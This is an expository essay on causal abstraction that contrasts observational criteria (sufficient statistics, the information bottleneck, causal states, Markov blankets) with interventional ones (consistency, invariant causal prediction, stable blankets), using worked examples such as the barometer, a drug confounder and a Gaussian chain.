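# Observational and Interventional Criteria for a Good Abstraction

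## Observing, intervening and summarising a system

An abstraction is a short description of a system that stands in for a detailed one. For example, a temperature stands in for the motions of many molecules, a total for a list of amounts, and the word "cat" for an array of pixels. People use such descriptions to predict what a system will do and to decide how to change it. A description can be good for prediction but useless for control. This has become a practical concern for researchers who try to describe artificial neural networks with a few meaningful variables.

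The standard example is a barometer, whose mercury falls when the air pressure drops, which also tends to bring a storm soon afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), which takes the example from Jeffrey, classes the link between mercury and storm as spurious, because low pressure causes both and neither causes the other. A low reading is therefore a good reason to expect a storm, but forcing the reading down by hand does not affect the weather. The reading may still cause something else. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, note that it may well cause a person to pack an umbrella. Asking whether a variable is a cause therefore makes sense only relative to some effect.

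### Prediction, independence and bits

The conditional probability P(y | x) is the probability that Y = y among the cases where X = x, and it equals P(x, y) divided by P(x). X and Y are independent when P(y | x) = P(y) for all values of x and y. A third variable S screens off X from Y when P(y | x, s) = P(y | s), which means that X and Y are independent given S. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term "screening off" in 1956.

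Suppose that pressure is low on half of all days and that the barometer reads it correctly 90% of the time, whether or not a storm follows. Suppose also that the probability of a storm is 0.7 after low pressure and 0.1 after high pressure. The overall probability of a storm is 0.4, rising to 0.64 after a low reading and falling to 0.16 after a high one. But on low-pressure days, the probability of a storm is 0.7 whatever the barometer reads, so pressure screens off the reading from the storm.

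Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the variable's possible values, where p is the probability of each value, and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The storm in the example has 0.97 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of the other. Reading the barometer reduces the storm's entropy to 0.79 bits on average, so the two share about 0.18 bits. Pressure and storm share about 0.30 bits. Mutual information given S is zero exactly when S screens off one variable from the other.

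All these quantities come from the joint distribution, which lists the probability of every combination of values, so they don't show which variable causes which. The storm and the reading share 0.18 bits whichever one we learn first, and that figure would be the same if barometer readings caused storms.

### Setting a variable

Representing causal direction requires a structural causal model. It consists of a set of variables, an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term, and a probability distribution for the noise. In the barometer model, pressure is determined by noise alone, while the reading and the storm each depend on pressure and their own noise. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. Under do(reading = low), the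 storm still depends on pressure, which the intervention does not affect, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.4. Observing a low reading without intervening would raise that probability to 0.64.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) give an even starker case in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Somebody rolls two dice and records only their sum X and their difference Y. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If the recorder instead writes down 2 as the sum regardless of the roll, this doesn't affect the dice, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is 1/6, the same as with no information at all.

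When X does affect Y, a confounder can distort how that effect appears in the data. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate beyond the effect of one on the other. In a second example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant people tend to show a symptom for which physicians tend to prescribe a drug. The drug saves every resistant patient who takes it, but everyone else who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant people and 30% of the others survive. In the records, 74% of those who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug appears to improve survival. But only 25% of the population would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if no one did.

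The arithmetic behind the reversal is worth writing out, since much of the later argument turns on it. With h for the confounder (here, resistance):

P(y | x) = the sum over h of P(y | x, h) · P(h | x)

P(y | do(x)) = the sum over h of P(y | x, h) · P(h)

The two lines differ only in their weights. Observation weights resistant people by their share of those who took the drug (74%), while intervention weights them by their share of the whole population (25%). If the confounder has the same distribution at every value of X, the two lines coincide, so observing X gives the same result as setting it.

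Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who devised the do() notation, arranges causal questions on three levels. Observational questions, at the lowest level, are about what seeing X tells us about Y. Interventional questions are about what happens to Y if we set X, and counterfactual questions are about what Y would have been had X been different, given what actually happened. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives everyday examples: whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, what will happen if the shop doubles its price, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but not necessarily those above it. In the drug example, a counterfactual question would be what share of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug. The model's answer is about 2%,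 which no experiment could check directly because nobody can go back and treat those patients.

### What it means to set a summary

Unlike the variables discussed so far, a summary has no equation of its own. The micro-variables are the variables of the detailed description, such as the pixels of an image, and a micro-state is a full setting of them. A summary, or macro-variable, is a function of the micro-variables that gives the same value to some different micro-states. For example, "contains a horizontal bar" has the same value for many images. Chalupka and colleagues say that pixels "constitute" the features of an image rather than cause them. A feature cannot change unless the pixels change, so it has no separate mechanism for do() to replace.

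The usual remedy is to define an intervention on the summary through the micro-variables. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) define do(S = s) as setting the micro-variables to any micro-state whose summary is s. The micro-state chosen, or the distribution it is drawn from, is the micro-realization of the intervention. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) also requires the modeller to write down the micro-realization. Someone who models diets by their effect on total cholesterol must state which diets are included, since the summary may introduce a different amount of error for a narrow range of diets than for a wide one.

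An observational criterion accepts a summary if it keeps the information in the micro-variables that helps predict the variables of interest, typically by screening off the micro-variables from those variables. An interventional criterion accepts a summary if intervening at the detailed level and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening. This requirement is called interventional consistency.

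An observational criterion needs only a joint distribution, which one can estimate from data collected without intervening. An interventional criterion needs a causal model or experiments, because the joint distribution almost never determines what an intervention would do. Suppose A and B are jointly normal with mean 0, variances 1 and 2, and covariance 1. "A causes B" and "B causes A" fit this distribution equally well. But setting B to 5 would leave A with mean 0 and variance 1 if A causes B, and would give A mean 2.5 and variance 0.5 if B causes A.

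Experimental results also need interpretation. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, imagine an experimenter who tests this pair. He holds B at 5, but A is now 1, and his colleague, who is sure that A causes B, objects that he must have intervened on A too. She may be right. But if she accepts an action as an intervention on B only when it leaves the distribution of A undisturbed, no experiment can count against her prediction, whichever way the causation runs. An interventional criterion therefore also needs an independent account of which actions in the world count as which do(). This need is pressing for summaries because many different actions produce the same value.

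### Three questions about a summary

Discussions of whether a summary is "really causal" tend to conflate three questions, about ambiguity, confounding and coarseness. Separating them is useful because a summary can do well on one and badly on another.

A summary is ambiguous if micro-states that share it have different effects. To avoid ambiguity, P(y | do(x)) should equal P(y | do(x′)) whenever x and x′ have the same summary. Total cholesterol is an ambiguous summary. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts that experimenters once assigned diets to raise or lower total cholesterol and reached contradictory results about heart disease. A diet can raise the total by raising low-density lipoprotein, which is bad for the heart, or high-density lipoprotein, which is good for it.

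Averages can have the same problem. In a toy model from *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), X₁ influences Y₁ while Y₂ influences X₂, and the summaries are the average of the two X's and the average of the two Y's. Adding Δ + c to X₁ and Δ − c to X₂ raises the X average by Δ for any number c. The Y's respond unless c = −Δ, which leaves X₁ unchanged. The direction of causation between the averages is also unclear, because a change in Y₂ changes X₂ and therefore the X average.

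It is disputed whether such cases make do() undefined. Hernán and Taubman argue that the effect of obesity on mortality has no definite value, because losing weight by diet and losing it by exercise have different consequences. On the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, Pearl (2015) replies that P(y | do(x)) refers to a hypothetical, minimal intervention on obesity itself, so it does not depend on any choice of method. This reply is convincing if obesity has its own equation in the model. It is less helpful if obesity is a function of finer bodily variables, because then obesity cannot be set on its own and one must again choose a micro-realization.

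Confounding is a separate issue, which concerns whether P(y | s) equals P(y | do(s)). For the barometer, the two unambiguously differ, because every way of moving the needle leaves the weather unchanged. The comparison is only informative if do(s) means something other than conditioning on s. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) considers what follows if an intervention on an aggregate is defined as conditioning on the aggregation rule. A confounder alone could then make the aggregate appear to affect the outcome, even if none of its components does.

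A useful summary should also be as coarse as its purpose allows. The full micro-state is never ambiguous, but only because it merges nothing. For prediction, the coarsest summary that works has one value for each observational class, which is a set of micro-states that predict the same distribution of Y when one observes them. For control, it has one value for each causal class, which is a set of micro-states that produce the same distribution of Y when one sets them.

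The main example in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* raises all three questions. Two hidden coins determine an image. Heads on the vertical coin puts a vertical bar in the image, and heads on the horizontal coin puts a horizontal bar in it. Some behaviour T depends on the horizontal bar and, directly, on the vertical coin. For illustration, let the probability of T be 0.1 with neither the horizontal bar nor heads on the vertical coin, 0.6 with the bar alone, 0.4 with heads alone and 0.9 with both. Painting a vertical bar into an image does not change how the vertical coin landed.

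| Summary of the image | Same effect for all images that share it? | Same probability of T when seen and when set? | Coarsest that works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal bar or none | Yes | Yes (0.75 with a bar) | Yes, for control |
| Vertical bar or none | No (0.75 or 0.25, depending on the horizontal bar) | No (0.65 seen; 0.5 set, with horizontal bars in half the images) | No, it misses the effect |
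| Both facts together | Yes | No (with both bars, 0.9 seen, 0.75 set) | Yes, for prediction |
| Whole image | Yes, trivially | No (same figures) | No |

Chalupka and colleagues prove that the two facts together keep everything in the image that helps to predict T, and that no other summary does so with less entropy. However, one of the two facts has no causal effect on T.

The table has no ambiguous summary that is equally good whether it is observed or set. Total cholesterol can be one if nothing confounds the two lipoproteins with heart disease and whoever sets the total draws the mix of the two from its natural distribution at that total. P(y | s) and P(y | do(s)) are then equal, but any particular diet may still do a patient good or harm.

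## Sufficient statistics, causal states and the information bottleneck

A minimal sufficient statistic is the coarsest summary that loses no predictive information. It has one value for each observational class. Physicists who study time series apply this idea to the past and future of a process, and call the resulting classes causal states. Machine-learning researchers use a looser version, the information bottleneck, which lets the summary lose some predictive information so that it can be shorter. All three are observational criteria.

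### Minimal sufficient statistics

A summary S of X is sufficient for Y if it screens off X from Y, so that P(y | x) depends on x only through S(x). If I(X; Y) stands for the mutual information of X and Y, this amounts to requiring I(S; Y) = I(X; Y). No summary of X can share more information with Y than X itself does (the data-processing inequality), so a sufficient statistic reaches the maximum. It is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. To construct it, give x and x′ the same value exactly when

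P(y | x) = P(y | x′) for every y.

If a summary instead merges two micro-states that predict different distributions of Y, someone who knows only the summary must predict a mixture of the two. The entropy of a mixture is higher than the average entropy of its parts, so the merger loses information about Y. Leaving aside micro-states that never occur, every sufficient statistic must therefore match or subdivide the partition that groups micro-states by the distribution of Y they predict. Subdividing it loses no information about Y but takes up more memory.

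In classical statistics, X is usually the data and Y is an unknown parameter θ. Ronald Fisher's factorization criterion then offers a quick test: S is sufficient for θ if and only if one can write

P(x | θ) = g(S(x), θ) · h(x),

where h does not involve θ. When one compares two values of θ in the light of the data, h(x) cancels, so only S(x) matters.

For example, someone picks either a fair coin or a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, at random, and flips it three times. A sequence with k heads has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)³⁻ᵏ, so the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, with h(x) = 1. Any sequence with two heads gives a 53% probability that the coin is the biased one, whichever flip came up tails. Three heads raise the probability to 77%, one head lowers it to 27%, and no heads lower it to 11%. The four probabilities differ, so the count is also minimal. Recording the order of the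 flips would take another 1.04 bits on average and add no information about the coin.

### The information bottleneck

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, traces the information bottleneck to the fact that most distributions lack exact minimal sufficient statistics. When X has finitely many values, however, the merging rule always produces one. That statistic is often useless, because two micro-states in real data seldom predict exactly the same distribution of Y, which leaves the rule nothing to merge.

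Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, start from the compression of speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, yet it loses none of the words. The older theory of lossy compression requires the user to specify in advance how bad each kind of distortion is, and nobody knows the right specification for speech. Tishby and his co-authors ask the user to name a second variable Y instead. If Y is the transcript, a good summary of the sound keeps the words, and if Y is the identity of the speaker, it keeps the features of the voice. The best summary is the one that minimises

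I(X; S) − β · I(S; Y).

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about X, which measures the memory it uses. The second is the number of bits it keeps about the target, which measures prediction, multiplied by a nonnegative weight β that the user chooses. Giving up one bit of memory improves the objective if it loses less than 1/β bits of prediction. At β = 0, prediction has no weight, so the best summary merges all values of X. The summary may also be random, so the same x can get different values.

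The coins show how the trade-off works.

| Summary of the three flips | Memory, I(X; S) | Information about the coin, I(S; Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 2.85 bits | 0.137 bits |
| Number of heads | 1.81 bits | 0.137 bits |
| Whether heads were in the majority | 0.91 bits | 0.100 bits |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The majority takes half as much memory as the number of heads and keeps 73% of the information about the coin. Among these four summaries, the total is lowest for keeping nothing when β is below about 9, for the majority when β is between about 9 and 24, and for the number of heads above that. The whole sequence is never best, because its extra bit of memory adds no information about the coin. Random summaries can beat all four at some values of β. The most information about Y that any summary can keep, plotted against the memory it uses, forms a rising concave curve, which *Information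 Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes as the border between feasible and unfeasible trade-offs. Each additional bit of memory therefore adds at most as much information about Y as the one before.

A formula that Tishby and his co-authors derive for the optimum shows why the minimal sufficient statistic is the lossless limit:

P(s | x) is proportional to P(s) · exp(−β · D(x, s)).

D(x, s) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between P(y | x) and P(y | s). It is zero when the summary and the micro-state predict the same distribution of Y, and positive otherwise. The micro-state x enters the formula only through P(y | x), so two micro-states in the same observational class have the same probability of being assigned each summary value, whatever β is. As β grows, the exponential penalises mismatches more heavily, and in the limit each micro-state is assigned only summary values that predict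 the same distribution of Y as it does. Tishby and colleagues call this limit "arbitrarily detailed quantization", though detail finer than the observational classes does not improve the prediction of Y. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, identify the limit with the minimal sufficient partition. They add that the iterative algorithm for finding bottleneck summaries may not remain valid there.

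The choice of β is harder to justify than the limit. In the same note, Shalizi and Crutchfield call both the value of β and the linear form of the trade-off ad hoc. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) remarks that mutual information seems to have been chosen intuitively, and that a connection with a well-posed coding problem came later.

### Causal states

Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, applies the merging rule to time series, with X as the entire past of a process and Y as its entire future. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) put two pasts in the same causal state if and only if they give the same distribution over futures of every length. The process's ε-machine consists of the causal states and the probabilities of moving from one to another while producing each symbol.

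A device prints 0s and 1s and has two internal states, A and B. In state A, it either prints 0 and stays in A or prints 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. In state B, it always prints 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in runs of even length.

An observer who sees only the symbols can recover the two states by applying the merging rule. If the past ends in 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after 011 or 01111, because the run of 1s may stop there. If the past ends in 01 or 0111, the run is unfinished and the next symbol must be 1. All pasts with a finished run also give the same probabilities for everything that comes later, as do all pasts with an unfinished run. The process therefore has two causal states, which correspond to A and B.

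No fixed number of recent symbols can replace these states, because a window containing only 1s does not show whether the run is finished. An observer who has seen only 1s should alternate between assigning state A a probability of 1/2 and 2/3 until a 0 reveals the current state. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) treats these temporary states of uncertainty as transient causal states, which reflect the effort needed to synchronise with the recurrent ones.

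The device spends two thirds of its time in A, so its causal state has an entropy of 0.92 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield call this entropy the statistical complexity of the process and interpret it as the amount of information about the past that the process stores. They prove that it is never less than the mutual information between past and future. In this example the two are equal, because an observer can also infer the present state from the future, by counting the 1s before the next 0. In other processes the statistical complexity can be much larger. If we exchange the two symbols that the device prints in state A, so that it prints a 0 when it moves to B, the statistical complexity is still 0.92 bits, but the mutual information falls to 0.25 bits.

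Three theorems in *Computational Mechanics* justify the construction. No summary of the past predicts the future better than the causal states. No summary that predicts equally well has lower entropy. Any summary that matches the causal states on both counts is the same partition of pasts, except for pasts with probability zero. The proofs assume a stationary process with discrete values and exactly known probabilities. The second theorem also assumes that the goal is to predict futures of every length. Someone who needs to predict only the next ten symbols can use less memory by merging pasts whose predictions first differ at the eleventh.

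The causal state screens off the past from the future, much as a natural latent makes several observables independent of one another. The construction also works without time. If an output depends only on the current input, the causal states are the classes of inputs that predict the same output distribution. These classes are again the minimal sufficient statistic. The philosopher Wesley Salmon arrived at essentially this partition in the 1970s while trying to explain what causation is, and called it the "statistical relevance basis". According to Shalizi and Crutchfield, apparently nobody had noticed its connection with sufficient statistics.

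### What makes a macrostate

Physicists describe a gas by its macrostate, a few variables such as pressure and volume, rather than by the positions and velocities of its molecules. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore argue that the choice of these variables reflects both the physics and what people are able to measure. Observers begin with some variables that they can measure and care about. If the history of those variables helps to predict their future even when their present values are known, the description is incomplete and the observers should refine it. Refinement ends when the history no longer helps, which makes the description Markovian. The resulting macrostates are the causal states of the original variables.

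For a particle moving at constant velocity, current position and velocity together determine the next position, but position alone does not. Likewise, a ferromagnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied to it earlier, but adding its present magnetisation to the description removes this dependence.

The procedure can also make a description coarser. In some liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules are symmetric end to end. If an observer records their average orientation as an arrow, chance determines which of the two opposite ways it points, so merging opposite directions loses no predictive power.

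Shalizi and Moore's calculation for a cubic centimetre of argon illustrates how much a good macrostate can leave out. They define a description's predictive efficiency as the fraction of its information that it shares with its own future. With temperature, pressure and the number of molecules held fixed, the internal energy has an entropy of 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 bits help to predict its value a millisecond later, giving an efficiency of 0.87. The full molecular description contains about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help to predict its future even a nanosecond ahead. Shalizi and Moore say that a coarse description emerges from a finer one if it has a higher predictive efficiency. Since the calculation holds temperature and pressure fixed, it covers spontaneous fluctuations but not the effects of heating or compressing the gas.

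On Shalizi and Moore's account, the dynamics determine the macrostates once somebody has chosen the observables, but not which observables to choose. They write that "Nature has no preferred questions." Thermodynamic and hydrodynamic descriptions of the same fluid can both be correct because one predicts totals and the other predicts local densities. Shalizi and Moore admit that their account does not explain some facts, including why temperature is a useful variable for almost every system.

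### Best prediction from least memory

The main argument for these criteria is that they yield the best possible predictions from the least memory. This argument does not depend on how the predictions are scored. Shalizi's notebook *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* cites Blackwell and Girshick's theorem that, for any loss function, the best strategy needs only a sufficient statistic, not the full data. A forecaster can therefore compute the summary before knowing which loss function will apply. The theorem covers decisions that do not affect the thing being forecast, such as whether to carry an umbrella.

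The criteria also require no experiments. Shalizi and Moore report that algorithms can reconstruct the causal states from observations alone and, under mild statistical assumptions, converge on the correct ones as the amount of data grows. This is useful for systems such as the weather, which researchers can record for decades but can hardly manipulate.

The choice between the strict and the loose version depends on the aim. In a 2000 note, Shalizi and Crutchfield recommend the bottleneck for practical lossy compression, and causal states for representing the "intrinsic computation or causal structure" of a natural process. The two approaches can also be combined, as in *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007), which uses a bottleneck-style algorithm to approximate the causal states.

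### Why "causal" does not mean interventional

The phrase "causal structure" means less than it appears to. *Computational Mechanics* uses what it calls the weakest mathematically usable sense of causation, which it attributes to David Hume. In this sense, one class of events causes another if the second always follows the first. Shalizi and Crutchfield then replace "always follows" with a fixed probability distribution over what follows. By this standard, a low barometer reading could count as a cause of storms. Some later presentations are more cautious. *Causal State Theory*, an undated slide, says the "role of interventions is unclear", and Shalizi's lecture *Information Theory and Optimal Prediction* (2018) calls the same classes "predictive states".

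The joint distribution doesn't determine how the two-state device, with its original symbols, responds to an intervention. Suppose its last two symbols are 00 and somebody changes the second one to a 1. The record now ends in 01, which belongs to causal state B, so the ε-machine predicts another 1 with certainty. This prediction is correct if the device computes each new symbol from the record. But if an internal mechanism produces the symbols, it is still in state A and the next symbol will be 0 half the time. Both kinds of device print the same sequences when nobody interferes. With the second kind, the record could then end in 010, which never occurs in an undisturbed record, so the joint distribution assigns no prediction to a past that contains it.

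According to *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), causal states offer counterfactual guarantees only if the system is fully observed or, equivalently, if interventions leave its conditional probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, they are "causal" in the sense used by the economist Clive Granger, for whom one time series causes another if the first one's past improves predictions of the second. The paper treats causal closure, which concerns the effects of interventions on a summary, as a separate property.

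The barometer illustrates why full observation matters. If X contains only the reading, the merging rule keeps low and high readings separate, even though forcing the needle does not affect the weather. If X also contains the pressure, the rule merges low and high readings wherever the pressure is the same. The summary then depends only on pressure, so forcing the needle no longer changes it.

Whether the same rule correctly guides intervention thus depends on whether the common cause is among the recorded variables. The information bottleneck has the same weakness. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) warns that when X and Y are heavily confounded, much of the information the bottleneck preserves is causally spurious, and proposes a version that measures information under interventions.

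## Markov blankets, and why the best predictors are not the stable ones

A sufficient statistic may combine variables in any way, for example by adding them up. A simpler kind of summary keeps some variables as they are and discards the rest. If the variables it keeps screen off Y from all the others, they form a Markov blanket of Y. Pearl introduced the term in 1988, and it usually refers to the smallest such set, as it does here. Keeping only the blanket loses no information about Y, so the alignment researcher John Wentworth uses blankets to choose what a summary keeps.

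This definition needs only the joint distribution. In a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, Y's blanket consists of its parents (direct causes), its children (direct effects) and the children's other parents.

The third group may seem surprising, since those variables need not affect Y or be affected by it. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) illustrate it in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* by adapting Pearl's burglar alarm example. Either a burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a surge in the electricity supply can set off the alarm. Surges and movement are normally unrelated, but once we know the alarm has gone off, learning of a surge makes movement less likely, because the surge already explains the alarm. The blanket of movement therefore contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the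 surge. It excludes a neighbour who phones when she hears the alarm, because her call adds no information about movement once we know whether the alarm went off.

The two definitions agree if the distribution has no independences beyond those that the graph implies, a condition called faithfulness. Faithfulness can fail if two effects cancel exactly.

### One distribution, several graphs

Suppose that X affects Y and Y affects Z:

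X = E₁, Y = X + E₂, Z = Y + E₃,

where the three noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. X then has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and Z has variance 3. The blanket of Y is {X, Z}.

A model with the arrows reversed fits the same distribution, as with the normal pair A and B earlier. Let Z be Gaussian with variance 3, let Y be 2Z/3 plus noise of variance 2/3, and let X be Y/2 plus noise of variance 1/2. This model reproduces every variance and covariance, and these fully determine a mean-zero Gaussian distribution. A third model, in which Y causes both X and Z, fits equally well. Y's only parent is X in the first model and Z in the second, and Y has no parents in the third, but its blanket is {X, Z} in all three.

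The data do rule out a model in which X and Z are separate causes of Y, because X and Z would then be independent, and here their covariance is 1. In linear Gaussian models generally, the joint distribution shows which variables are directly linked and the direction of some links, but many directions remain ambiguous (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015, *Causal inference using invariant prediction*).

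### The chain under intervention

From here on, we assume the first model is true. X and Z differ from Y by E₂ and E₃ respectively. These errors are independent and have equal variance, so the best prediction of Y from its blanket is the average, (X + Z)/2. Its error is (E₂ − E₃)/2, and its mean squared error is 0.5. Predicting Y from its parent alone gives a mean squared error of 1.

Now somebody sets Z at random, independently of X and Y, with the same variance of 3 as before. The blanket predictor's error becomes X/2 + E₂ − Z/2, with a mean square of 1/4 + 1 + 3/4 = 2. This equals the variance of Y, so always predicting 0 would do just as well. The parent predictor's mean squared error is still 1, because setting Z does not affect X or Y. A forecaster who looked at X and Z separately would not notice the change, since each has the same distribution as before. Only the covariance between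 them has changed, from 1 to 0.

The mean squared errors under other interventions show how far the lesson extends.

| Regime | Blanket, (X + Z)/2 | Parent, X | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| X set at random, variance 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Z set at random, variance 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Y set at random, variance 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The blanket gives the best predictions under observation and when somebody sets X. It fails when somebody sets Z, because Z then no longer depends on Y. The parent, X, predicts equally well under any intervention on X or Z. Intervening on Y itself disables the equation that linked Y to X, so predicting from X is then worse than using no information, while Z still depends on Y.

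The size of the intervention also matters. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, study this chain with a milder intervention that adds a constant c to Z but leaves its dependence on Y in place. The blanket predictor's error is then 0.5 + c²/4, which is lower than the parent predictor's error as long as c is below about 1.4. A forecaster who expects only small disturbances therefore has good reason to keep Z.

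Fitting one regression to data collected under many values of c helps only partly. Pfister and colleagues calculate that the weight on Z is 1/(2 + V), where V is the variance of c across the regimes. The weight falls from 1/2 when V is 0 to 1/10 when V is 8, and reaches zero only in the limit of infinitely strong interventions. A regression trained on weak interventions can therefore still predict badly under stronger ones.

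The difference between X and Z is even greater for control. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1 on average, but raising Z has no effect on Y. The average (X + Z)/2 is a minimal sufficient statistic for Y. Yet it is ambiguous in the sense defined earlier, because setting X to 1 and Z to 0 affects Y differently from setting X to 0 and Z to 1.

### Finding causes by looking for invariance

Peters and colleagues use the stability of the parents to search for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, needs data from at least two regimes, but the user does not have to know which variables the interventions affected. For every set of candidate predictors, it tests whether a regression of Y on that set has the same coefficients and error distribution in all regimes. It reports only the variables that belong to every set that passes.

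Reporting only the variables shared by every set that passes the test keeps false discoveries rare. If each test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a set, the set of Y's true parents passes at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, every reported variable is a parent. The guarantee assumes that nobody intervenes on Y and, in the basic version, that the relationships are linear and no hidden variable affects both Y and its parents.

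Suppose the data for the chain come from the undisturbed system and from the regime in which X has variance 4. The empty set fails because the variance of Y changes from 2 to 5, and Z alone fails because its regression coefficient changes from 2/3 to 5/6. The sets {X} and {X, Z} both pass, and X is the only variable they share, so the method correctly returns X. If the second regime instead sets Z, both {X} and the empty set pass, so the method returns nothing. Interventions on Y's effects can rule those variables out as causes, but they do not identify Y's actual causes. With only one regime, the empty set always passes, so the method never yields a causal conclusion from undisturbed data alone.

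Peters and colleagues tested the method on yeast, using the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 undisturbed samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. When they searched for the causes of a gene's activity, they withheld the deletions they would later use to check the results. The method produced eight pairs of genes that could be checked this way, and six were correct, meaning that deleting the first gene moved the activity of the second into the top or bottom 1% of its undisturbed range. About 9% of random pairs meet this standard. Ranking pairs by their correlation in the combined data gave two correct pairs out of eight. The test is encouraging but small, and the result depends on the settings. When they relaxed their requirement on how well a model must fit, the method produced 21 pairs, of which nine were correct.

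In their simulations, invariant causal prediction kept the rate of false selections at or below the intended 5%, while every rival's rate reached 40% or more in some settings. Keeping the rate this low means it often misses real causes. A rival that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best at recovering the exact set of parents in 54 of the 100 settings, compared with 23 for invariant causal prediction.

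### Between the parents and the blanket

Keeping only the parents can discard useful information. Suppose Y has a second child, W = Y + E₄, with noise of the same size, and people intervene on Z but never on W. The average of X and W predicts Y with an error of 0.5, whatever anyone does to Z. Adding Z would reduce the error to 1/3 in the undisturbed system, but interventions on Z could then make the prediction unreliable.

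Pfister and colleagues call {X, W} the stable blanket of Y. It is the Markov blanket of Y among the variables left after removing every child of Y on which somebody intervenes directly, along with everything downstream of those children. They prove that the stable blanket has the lowest mean squared error, averaged across regimes, of all the sets that give the same prediction of Y from the same values in every regime. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) strengthens this result by showing that, among predictors that use no information from the removed variables, the stable blanket has the lowest error in each regime separately, so it is never worse than the parents. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends the construction to systems with unrecorded variables and feedback loops, but leaves open how to find the best set from data.

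The stable blanket of Y is its whole Markov blanket if nobody intervenes, and shrinks to Y's parents if people intervene on every variable except Y. The observational criterion and the strict causal one are thus two extremes, and which predictors to use depends on which interventions one expects.

### Does a blanket mark a real boundary?

Some theorists of life and mind have treated Markov blankets as physical boundaries, such as a cell membrane or the edge of a mind. Most of them work with the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It holds that living systems persist by minimising variational free energy, an upper bound on how surprising their sensory inputs are.

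*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) simulates a "primordial soup" of particles that interact over short distances. Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically and labelled the eight most densely connected ones "internal". Their Markov blanket, made up of their parents, children and children's other parents, surrounded them like a cell membrane. He classed blanket particles as "sensory" if external particles affected them and as "active" otherwise.

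Bruineberg and colleagues object that this confuses a feature of a model with a feature of the world. They call the feature of the model a Pearl blanket, which is used to work out which variables matter to an inference, and the feature of the world a Friston blanket. They argue that the success of the statistical tool does not show that physical systems have Friston blankets. They are not surprised that the blanket looked like a membrane, since the particles were dense and mostly affected their neighbours. They also point out that Friston left Newtonian forces out of the network, and that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have changed the network.

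Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spine make the leg kick, and either a command from the patient's brain or a blow from the doctor's hammer can activate them. The hammer and the command are therefore parents of the same child, so the hammer is in the command's Markov blanket. If the blanket were the patient's boundary, the doctor's hammer would be part of that boundary. Adding the stretched tendon to the model, between the hammer and the neurons, would replace the hammer with the tendon in the blanket, although nothing about the patient would have changed. They conclude that where a blanket lies depends partly on the modeller's choices.

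Defenders of the stronger reading argue that the modeller does not choose the boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues quote Maxwell Ramstead and co-authors, who argued in a 2019 paper that blankets result from a system's own dynamics, so that living systems "carve out their own boundaries". This is a fair point about a system whose variables and couplings are already fixed, as in a simulation, but we would still have to choose which variables to use for a patient and a hammer.

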